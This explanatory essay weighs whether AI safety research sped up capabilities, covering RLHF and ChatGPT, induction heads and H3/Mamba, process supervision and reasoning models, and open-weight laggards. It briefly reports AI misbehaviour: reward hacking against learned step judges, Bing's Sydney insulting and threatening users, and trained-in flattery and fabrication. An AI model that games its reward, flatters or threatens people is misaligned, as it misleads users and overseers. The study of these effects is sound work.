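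When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. John Schulman, who led the work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that his team had built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer model that finished training in early 2022. Few people at OpenAI expected much from it. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that the company had already trained the much stronger GPT-4, and that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested the chatbot liked it but didn't rave about it. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

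### Christiano's guess of a few days

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023. He argued that it was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then many people with no interest in safety would have had reason to develop it. He also argued that safety research in general has only small side effects. Finally, he thought that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress at first but sped it up later, cancelling most of the benefit of the delay.

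He also thought the early work had been useful for safety. Several more ambitious proposals build on RLHF, including *debate*, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. Researchers can also learn more about how RLHF fails by using it than by speculating. But he conceded that he had misjudged when the more ambitious methods would start working, having expected them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He considered this the best argument against the value of his work, because OpenAI's safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

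Much later he added a footnote of numbers he called wild guesses. He put himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" in those years and perhaps shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

These guesses are consistent with each other. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.3 per cent of that is 4.4 days. If "a few tenths" means 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, the range is 3 to 7 days. His ranking is also possible, because 100 people who each added 0.3 per cent would account for 30 per cent of progress, leaving 70 per cent for everyone else. None of this shows that 0.3 per cent is right, since he may have worked out one figure from the other.

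An acceleration of 0.3 per cent is a lot for one person when Christiano's limit for the side effects of all safety researchers is 1 per cent. But the footnote also covers his involvement in training early language models, which was closer to ordinary capabilities work, and the field was much smaller then. He accepts that it would be wrong to dismiss an acceleration of this size, but he doesn't think a week was worth much in 2018, when so few people were working to reduce the risks of AI.

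One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even when it is inevitable, and that the main effect of nearly all science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. This is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived two years early, that gave alignment researchers more time to study it but also gave companies more time to sell it.

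### How many weeks was ChatGPT worth?

Habryka was surprised to read, just after ChatGPT's success, that RLHF hardly affected revenue. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and that defenders of the research had denied this.

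Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable, because so many other causes had a claim on the same investment. Habryka then explained how he had reached it:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally.
- It varied by about 50 per cent from year to year.
- About half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well particular products did.
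- ChatGPT, the most successful AI product so far, could plausibly account for 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which is $10 billion.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably willing to accept the $10 billion figure, since it was only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

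Christiano's other estimates fit a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power 0.3. If this model also holds for money, it gives similar results. A 2 to 5 per cent increase in investment would speed up progress by 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, or two to five days for each year the increase lasts. Three years of extra investment would bring progress forward by about one to two weeks.

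Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go much more directly into building very capable systems than most AI investment does, so each dollar would speed up their development three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this assumption alone could explain their disagreement. Habryka said he was very unsure of the multiplier, which he had adapted from an earlier guess of ten that he called random.

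His estimate was also high because he thought extra investment would probably attract still more, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He needs effects like these to reach 16 weeks, because the simple model gives only about 5 to 11 weeks even with five times the extra money, sustained for three years.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
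| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion, if AI investment is defined broadly | About $10 billion |
| Effect of that money per dollar | No special multiplier | 3 to 5 times that of other AI investment |
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Easy access, the chat format and better underlying models | RLHF, for at least half of its impact |
| Acceleration due to ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

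The estimate also depends on total investment. A reader doubted that large companies could usefully spend as much as Habryka supposed, and guessed that the major ones would invest about $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20 per cent increase, which in the simple model would speed up AI by about 20 days for each year it lasted. But a smaller total also makes it less plausible that one product added $10 billion.

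Both men also worried about effects that are hard to measure in weeks. Apart from the lost time, Habryka was most concerned that ChatGPT would bring in more companies, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. Another reader thought the two companies might welcome regulation that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Christiano said later in 2023 that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but he was glad that governments had started discussing AI policy when they did.

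These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If half of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF, Habryka's range for RLHF alone would be 4 to 8 weeks, still far more than Christiano's few days. The rest of their disagreement is about what OpenAI could have released without RLHF.

### Would imitation have worked as well?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. GPT-3.5 was considerably better than GPT-3, which contradicts Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only important difference.

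Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning helped. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Scale is a data company that supplied some of the contractors for InstructGPT, so it had an interest in the method's success. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement.

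The comparison understates what human feedback contributed, because the older model, text-davinci-002, had already learned from human ratings. OpenAI had trained it on its own highly rated answers as well as on answers that people wrote. The two models may also have had different training data. One user who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

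The InstructGPT experiments compared the methods more carefully, and people preferred the RLHF model's answers to the supervised model's 73 per cent of the time. This substantial advantage might still make little difference to sales if customers would have been happy with the supervised model's answers.

Another argument for RLHF is that companies worry more about a chatbot's worst answers than its typical ones. Habryka pointed out that earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners with offensive statements, and he thought it would be much harder to prevent this by writing examples for a model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues' results give this argument little support. Their supervised model was the least toxic they tested, though people also liked its answers least, perhaps because they were very short or broken.

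In February 2023, Microsoft seemed to provide a natural experiment when it released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known by its code name Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal, because a company using the next-best method for several months had produced an "economically unviable" chatbot.

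This is weak evidence, because Bing's chatbot differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. Microsoft later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4, a more powerful model than the one behind ChatGPT. It could also search the web, and users deliberately published text for it to find. Microsoft may also have trained it badly. Another participant in the discussion noticed that it repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA didn't do, although neither had RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, its chatbot would still fail much worse than ChatGPT. Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, the kind of crude fix that Christiano had said could replace RLHF for a while.

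Schulman's judgement is more useful, because he built the product. Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for supervised fine-tuning. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close", though not easily. It would have required people to correct the model's own answers and retrain it several times. One round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model can't perfectly imitate text it wouldn't have produced itself.

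On this account, Christiano was right that OpenAI could have made a similar product without reinforcement learning. But Schulman's alternative still relies on people repeatedly judging what the model writes, and he said the method looks a bit like reinforcement learning. A company that had never worked on human feedback would probably have needed time to discover that simple imitation wasn't enough.

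### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano told Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) that his contribution to RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration", because he had expected it to happen at some point. He thought Schulman's team would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier safety work. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success.

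Habryka wasn't persuaded. He said Schulman also cared about safety and might not have pursued RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman's recollections partly support each side. He told Patel that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3, as Christiano said. They became interested in chat through a project on answering questions using web pages, because people who ask one question usually want to ask another. But he told Manke that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" after colleagues had used human feedback to train models that summarise text. Without the safety team's work, there would have been no such effort at OpenAI for him to join, and he might have taken longer to see the potential of human feedback.

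Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano. He said that the only other laboratory with one was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. This wasn't quite true, because DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, two months before ChatGPT's release. But one of the researchers behind Sparrow was Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team. The early efforts at all three companies involved people from the same small group, so they don't show that others would have developed the method independently.

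Companies had little reason to develop RLHF before they had language models worth selling. Habryka thought it significant that a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a competitor building a similar chatbot. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. But GPT-3.5 wasn't ready until early 2022, so for most of that time nobody could have built a chatbot as good as ChatGPT. Others might have taken several years to rediscover RLHF if we count from the 2017 paper, but only months if we count from when the method became valuable.

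Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. Suppose that without the early safety work, an equally successful chatbot would have appeared six months later, and the 2 to 5 per cent of extra investment would have started six months later too. In the simple model, the earlier start then sped up AI by 1 to 3 days. With Habryka's multiplier of three to five, the speedup is 3 to 13 days. For it to be several weeks, the lag must have been much longer than six months, or the early start must have changed the race between companies in a way that a later start wouldn't have.

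### What happened to RLHF after ChatGPT

Developers have since found substitutes for nearly every part of the method. Anthropic showed in 2022 that an AI model could make many of the comparisons in place of people. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Other researchers trained models to imitate answers from text-davinci-003.

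The industry might still have struggled without RLHF. The Stanford researchers derived their method from the mathematics of RLHF, and a model that imitates text-davinci-003 benefits indirectly from the human feedback that shaped it. These substitutes show that no single component was essential, but not how soon anyone would have found them if OpenAI hadn't made RLHF work first.

Training on preferences has also remained important. Schulman said in 2024 that GPT-4's rating in comparisons with other chatbots had risen by about 100 points since its release, enough to beat the original version 64 per cent of the time, and that most of the gain came from further training of this general kind. The 2026 RLHF Book lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's answers more direct and concise, and with making the models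 useful every day. According to the lecture, earlier models had already learned to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. This fits Christiano's view that RLHF improved on a product that supervised training had made possible.

Reinforcement learning has become more important than Christiano and Habryka assumed in their 2023 estimates, which they made before reasoning models existed. Developers train these models by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems, which a computer can check without human judges. This would have given companies a strong reason to apply reinforcement learning to language models even if nobody had worked on human feedback. But between 2017 and 2020, OpenAI's safety researchers had already built much of the software and gained much of the experience needed to do so. If that helped the first reasoning models arrive sooner, an effect neither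 estimate included, Christiano's estimate of a few days could be too low.

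## Can a safety paper contain an insight that changes the frontier?

RLHF is the best-known candidate for a safety result that changed the course of AI. Most safety papers have far less influence, but one exception could matter more than all the others together. A *pivotal insight* is a rare result that changes the direction or pace of the field and would otherwise have come much later. Many people who urge caution accept that the typical safety paper is harmless, but worry about the rare one that contains a pivotal insight.

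Writing about interpretability in April 2023, safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described the effects of research as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results account for most of the total effect. Their example was the paper that introduced the Transformer, which probably had major consequences for all of AI. They warned that a researcher who has published five minor results without doing harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too. If one paper in a thousand contained a pivotal insight, a researcher would still have a 99.5 per cent chance of publishing five papers without one.

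### How understanding a model could help to improve it

Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability research might improve capabilities. First, making a network easier to understand might also make it more efficient, though in 2023 they knew of no case where it had. Second, researchers elsewhere might read about a mechanism inside existing models and design a better one. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers like this, both motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, as the researchers who wrote them had confirmed. Third, interpretability tools might speed up ordinary engineering, because a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept may need fewer training runs to teach it.

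The usual before-and-after test for a capability externality would detect a direct improvement but not the other two effects. A paper that explains how existing models work doesn't change any model, so the test would show no gain, even if someone else later used the explanation to build a more capable model.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked colleagues for their views. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought that publishing almost all interpretability work was straightforwardly good and that its side effects were a low priority. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities. But he considered indirect effects too hard to track, and thought that trying to avoid them would paralyse the field. He was more concerned about which projects people chose, since research that is too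 harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone advance capabilities.

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, was more worried. He thought the field had barely begun to understand neural networks. He guessed that to align a system properly, researchers might need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, roughly as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He expected that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements, because people had found current designs mostly by poorly informed guesswork and much better ones probably existed.

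If Bushnaq is right, the lack of capability gains from interpretability so far isn't reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, so the lack of gains may only show that the tools aren't yet good enough for either. Nanda agreed that the field had achieved little for either because it wasn't very good yet, but he still expected successful interpretability research to be far better on balance than most capabilities work.

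Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, guessed in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability research wasn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first, and would need to stop publishing before it did. He proposed a network of researchers at different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. He also thought that people who want AI researchers to keep insights private should start with open capabilities research, which he considered a much bigger problem.

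Soares's advice works only if researchers can tell in time that they are close to a dangerous insight. The work on induction heads is a useful test case because it looked harmless but later helped other people design a new kind of language model.

### From induction heads to hybrid models

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of *induction heads*, small parts of a Transformer that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Professor Okafor" and later contains the word "Professor" again, an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Professor" and makes the model more likely to continue with "Okafor". Olsson and colleagues argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

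Induction heads rely on attention, the operation by which a Transformer compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the earlier ones. Attention is expensive for long texts, because twice as many tokens require about four times as many comparisons. A *state space model* avoids this by keeping a running summary of the text, called the state. At step i it combines the previous state with the new input u to get a new state x and an output y:

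xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here A, B, C and D are matrices. The computation a state space model needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but these models were noticeably worse than Transformers at language.

In December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, used the work on induction heads to find out why. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, they gave small models two tests. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model must produce the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In the associative-recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". Existing state space models did poorly on both. They concluded that these models were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens in different parts of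 a text.

They designed a new layer, H3, to fix both weaknesses. It makes three versions of the input, called Q, K and V, and combines them with two state space models:

output = Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". When the model reaches "3", SSM₁ still holds the previous token, "a". Multiplying its output by V passes the "3" to SSM₂, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the stored "3". The layer can therefore do much the same job as an induction head without comparing every pair of tokens.

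The puzzle scores in the table are for models with only two layers. The last column gives the *perplexity* on web text of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The hybrids keep two layers of ordinary attention.

| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
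| GSS (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS hybrid | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer, and the H3 hybrid was better than the Transformer. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. These did better than Transformers of the same size on most of the language tasks tested, and a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast.

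In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the induction and recall puzzles and used them to design Hyena, a successor to H3 that generalises it and needs no attention layers. With 335 million parameters, Hyena predicted text as well as a Transformer but needed 20 per cent less compute to train. This 25 per cent gain in efficiency is equivalent to about 30 days of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. But the figure would apply to the frontier only if the gain held for vastly larger models and no leading laboratory had anything similar.

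*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. It predicts that the two papers won't speed up AI much, because this type of design is unlikely to become the state of the art.

That prediction now looks partly wrong. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, introduced Mamba, a state space model whose basic block simplifies H3's. They also tested it on an induction-head puzzle. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, use Mamba layers in place of most attention layers, as do Nvidia's later Nemotron 3 models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) combine attention with a related design developed to improve on Mamba. Hyena's clearest success has been in biology, where the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2 uses one of its descendants.

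These are real products, but none of the hybrid language models was the most capable in the world when it appeared. Their main advantage is that they process long texts faster and at lower cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose enough about their best models for outsiders to know whether those models use similar layers. On the public evidence, this line of work has produced useful efficiency gains across the industry, but nobody has shown that it advanced the frontier.

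The safety paper probably wasn't necessary for these gains either. The associative-recall puzzle comes from a 2016 paper on a different kind of network, and the older state space models did badly enough on it to reveal a problem. The H3 layer was also loosely inspired by linear attention, an earlier attempt to make attention more efficient. The GSS hybrid is stronger evidence, because its designers hadn't used the induction-head test, yet it was 0.8 points better than the Transformer, compared with 1.0 for the H3 hybrid. Most of the hybrids' advantage in this experiment therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer, which the industry also later adopted.

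The induction-head test did help more with models that have no attention. H3 on its own was 3 points better than GSS, and its structure later influenced Mamba. The safety paper may have saved the Stanford team a few months by showing them what to look for. If so, it brought forward a series of improvements that others would have reached in a slightly different way. A lead of a few months in 2022 has little direct effect on capabilities that arrive in 2026 or later.

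The case still shows that a paper's effects on capabilities can be hard to foresee. Someone who assessed the induction-heads paper before publication would have found no effect on any model's scores. The paper also describes a single mechanism in existing models, which is close to the kind of result that Hobbhahn and Chan considered least risky.

### How much do reasoning models owe to step-by-step supervision?

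The clearest other candidate is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., May 2023). It compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems: *outcome supervision*, which trains the model only on whether the final answer is right, and *process supervision*, which trains it on whether each step is right.

Process supervision needs much more human work. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 write solutions one step per line, and contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To avoid wasting their time on obvious errors, OpenAI mostly showed them wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly. OpenAI published the resulting data set, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

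The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with four steps rated at 90 per cent each would score 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. To test the method, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 difficult problems and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of the problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, process supervision scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for outcome supervision and 61.3 per cent for choosing the most common answer.

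Lightman and colleagues presented this partly as alignment work. A model rewarded only for right answers can learn to reach them by bad reasoning, whereas process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow. OpenAI said in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that the method had a "negative alignment tax", since it made models both safer and better at mathematics, and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. However, the experiments measured only whether the chosen answers were correct, so they support the claim about capabilities much better than the claim about safety.

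"Let's Verify Step by Step" looked like a good candidate for a safety paper of the period with a pivotal insight. Davidson and colleagues used its smaller-scale experiments to estimate that process supervision was worth as much as eight times the training compute on mathematics problems. Sixteen months after the paper's release, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1, and it credits Lightman, Kosaraju and two of their co-authors among the main contributors.

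But Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to reason better, and they left reinforcement learning, which they called a natural next step, for later. Supervising individual steps wasn't new either. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the two methods in 2022 and found similar final performance on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues thought the results differed mainly because of the amount of data, since process supervision did better only when they had a lot of it.

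DeepSeek then showed that a developer could train a reasoning model without step-level rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model of the same name, describes an early version trained by reinforcement learning alone. A computer checked whether the final answer was right and the response had the required format, but did not check the reasoning. During training, the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it learned by itself to check its work and try other approaches.

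DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarises the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model trained against a learned judge also learns to score well without reasoning well (reward hacking), and retraining the judge adds work. DeepSeek accepted that these reward models could help to rank finished answers, which is what OpenAI had used them for, but found them not worth the extra work in large-scale training.

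Later papers mostly support DeepSeek's decision for problems whose answers a computer can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that checking final answers gives enough information even when the reasoning is long, and that rewarding each step might have prevented the model from learning to correct itself. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a learned judge of steps, or process reward model, brings back the opportunities for cheating that automatic checks of final answers had removed. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process reward models also tend to fail on mathematics harder than the benchmarks they were developed for.

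Process supervision has lasted longer where there is no final answer to check, as in a mathematical proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a series of methods that replace OpenAI's human labels with cheaper ones, and adds a method that gets labels from Lean, a programming language that can check proofs automatically. DeepSeek itself trained a proof-writing model against a learned checker in late 2025, though that checker grades whole proofs rather than individual steps. To build AI systems that do research with no answer key, developers may need better ways to judge reasoning, and the 2023 paper could then matter more than it seems to now.

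So the public recipe for reasoning models draws little on step-by-step supervision as a method. OpenAI's own recipe may have benefited more from that research, since some of the same people worked on both and had spent a year studying how language models go wrong in mathematics. If this experience let OpenAI produce o1 two months sooner, the frontier would have been well ahead for those two months, because reasoning models were a large gain. The direct effect would then have disappeared, since OpenAI would have had such a model anyway. Publication probably mattered even less than the research, because OpenAI had the result first and other developers found a simpler way.

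### One paper in a thousand

Both cases came close, but neither was clearly pivotal, and two cases can't show how likely the next paper is to be pivotal. Suppose one safety paper in a thousand brings AI progress forward by 100 days and the other 999 have no effect. The average effect is 100/1,000 = 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours, even though no paper has an effect of that size. A reviewer who examined the papers one at a time would nearly always conclude, correctly, that the paper was harmless.

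The result for the whole field depends on how many papers it produces. Strauss and colleagues counted 1,178 safety papers, or roughly 220 a year. The table shows the result for different probabilities that a paper contains a pivotal insight, assuming each such insight is worth 100 days.

| Share of papers with a pivotal insight | Average per paper | Total per year (220 papers) | Chance that 1,178 papers include none |
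|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 day | 220 days | Below 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 22 days | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 minutes | 2.2 days | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 minutes | 5 hours | 99% |

If one safety paper in a thousand contained an insight worth 100 days of progress, the 220 papers published each year would add an average of 22 days of progress, about six times Christiano's informal limit of 1 per cent. At one in ten thousand, they would stay below the limit. To stay within it, no more than one paper in about 6,000 could contain such an insight, or about one every 27 years.

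We can't tell from the historical record which of these possibilities is right. If somebody examined all 1,178 papers and found no pivotal insight, that would rule out a rate of one in a hundred, but it would be unsurprising at either one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Finding exactly one wouldn't help much, because the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one in 47,000 to one in 210. The examiner would also have to decide whether a paper such as *Let's Verify Step by Step* counts, and people who know the field well would disagree.

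The 100 days is also a guess, though not an extreme one. At fifteenfold yearly growth, a method that makes training 2.1 times as efficient is worth 100 days, provided that nobody else would have found it for at least that long after the leaders began using it. A few of the ordinary improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured were about that large, and they estimate that the Transformer was worth about 585 days. If one safety paper in 10,000 contained an insight as large as the Transformer, it would add 1.4 hours to the average, more than half as much as the original example. The average may therefore depend mostly on events so rare that nobody has seen one.

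A researcher deciding about a particular paper, however, needs to know the risk for that kind of paper rather than the average for the field. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that foundational insights into how networks work carried the most risk, because they can lead to new designs and training methods. They thought tools that only detect something inside a model carried less, and further evidence for an established finding very little. Suppose that foundational papers make up a tenth of the total and contain all the pivotal insights. In the example, each would then cause an average acceleration of one day, and researchers writing the other nine-tenths could safely ignore the problem.

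A commenter on the H3 case study proposed a different distinction, between general research and research specific to alignment. The commenter argued that general work, such as Anthropic's exploration of how Transformers work, mostly helps capabilities, because capability improvements are easier to find and more people are looking for them. Research on something specific to alignment, such as how a model represents values, should produce fewer accidental capability gains. Chan replied that exploratory research aims to understand models thoroughly, not to solve a particular problem, and that critics should judge it by that aim. Another participant thought such research was more likely to help with problems nobody had yet identified. This participant also questioned the commenter's reasoning, arguing that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a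 single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable.

### How rare are discoveries that nobody else was close to?

Defenders of the marginal view can answer that the probability must be very low, because a pivotal insight must both have a large effect and be one that others would have taken a long time to find. Scientists usually work on problems that others are working on too, and discoveries that nobody else was close to making seem to be rare. Historians can seldom be sure that a discovery was of this kind, since they can't observe how long the rest of the field would have taken to make it.

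A result that is far ahead of its field can have a very long lag and still change almost nothing. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them in 1900, a lag of 34 years. His paper had almost no influence during that time because hardly anyone saw its importance.

A safety paper can therefore be pivotal only if its idea is unusual enough that the leading laboratories wouldn't soon have found it, but familiar enough that their engineers recognise its value and can use it. The work on induction heads met the second condition better than the first. It gave other researchers a simple puzzle they could try at once, but a similar puzzle already existed, and the Stanford team was already looking for ways to improve state space models.

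Safety research may still produce such ideas more often than ordinary AI research does. People are slow to rediscover an idea when few of them are looking in the right place and nobody expects to profit from it, as was true of much of interpretability in 2022. As more people join the field and companies begin to pay for its results, others should rediscover its ideas sooner. The same growth could also make each result more useful for capabilities. A commenter on Soares's essay, recalling a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, gave one reason. Researchers have found most improvements by trying design changes and seeing what works better, but this gets more expensive as models grow, so they may turn to interpretability for ideas about what to try.

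### Has interpretability improved a leading model?

In early 2023, Hendrycks knew of no leading model that interpretability had made more accurate, and Chan gave a similar reply when people raised H3. Chan wrote under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept working at larger scale. He wasn't entirely reassured, because so few new ideas of any kind work at larger scale that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

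Descendants of H3 now work in hybrid models far larger than the original, which weakens part of this reply. Hendrycks's narrower claim about leading models has held up better, at least on public evidence.

Influence can also be too diffuse to trace. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has written widely read explanations of neural networks, and some people think these have improved many engineers' judgement, as a good textbook would. Others doubt that engineers learn much from them about making models better. Neither side can point to a particular model that would have been worse without his work, but we would expect that whether his influence was broad or negligible.

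Since 2025 researchers have used interpretability during training, so better evidence should become available. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. By adding one of these directions during further training, they kept the model from acquiring the trait, with little loss on a general knowledge test. In early 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire used the internal signals of a 12-billion-parameter Google model to detect likely false statements, and trained the model by rewarding it for correcting or withdrawing them. When run with these detectors, the trained model was 58 per cent less likely to make things up, and its scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

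Both results come from small models, and they are close to the ideal of making a system safer without making it more capable in general. But they show that interpretability can now guide training, which wasn't true when Hendrycks and Chan replied. A company could use the same technique to reward whatever internal signal accompanies good reasoning. If that worked, it would speed up engineering in the way Hobbhahn and Chan described, and the first company to benefit might not publish its method.

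Research on how models work internally has already affected the design of at least one model from a leading laboratory, although the research wasn't done for safety. In 2023 a team from MIT, Meta and other institutions found that Transformers direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text regardless of what those tokens mean, apparently because the standard formula forces each attention head to attend to something. OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss models, released in 2025, include a learned adjustment that lets a head attend to nothing. OpenAI hasn't published how much this helps or whether its most capable models include it.

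## Is it harmless when a safety paper only helps laggards catch up?

A capability gain that only helps laggards catch up can still do harm, because it lets more developers reach dangerous capabilities. It also shortens the leading developer's lead, which may leave that developer less time to be careful. Defenders of the marginal view often argue that a gain does no harm if the leading laboratories already have it, which would be true if the danger from AI depended only on the best system in the world.

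### How far behind the followers are

The easiest followers to measure are *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the frontier wasn't significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model can pass it while probably still being a little worse. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

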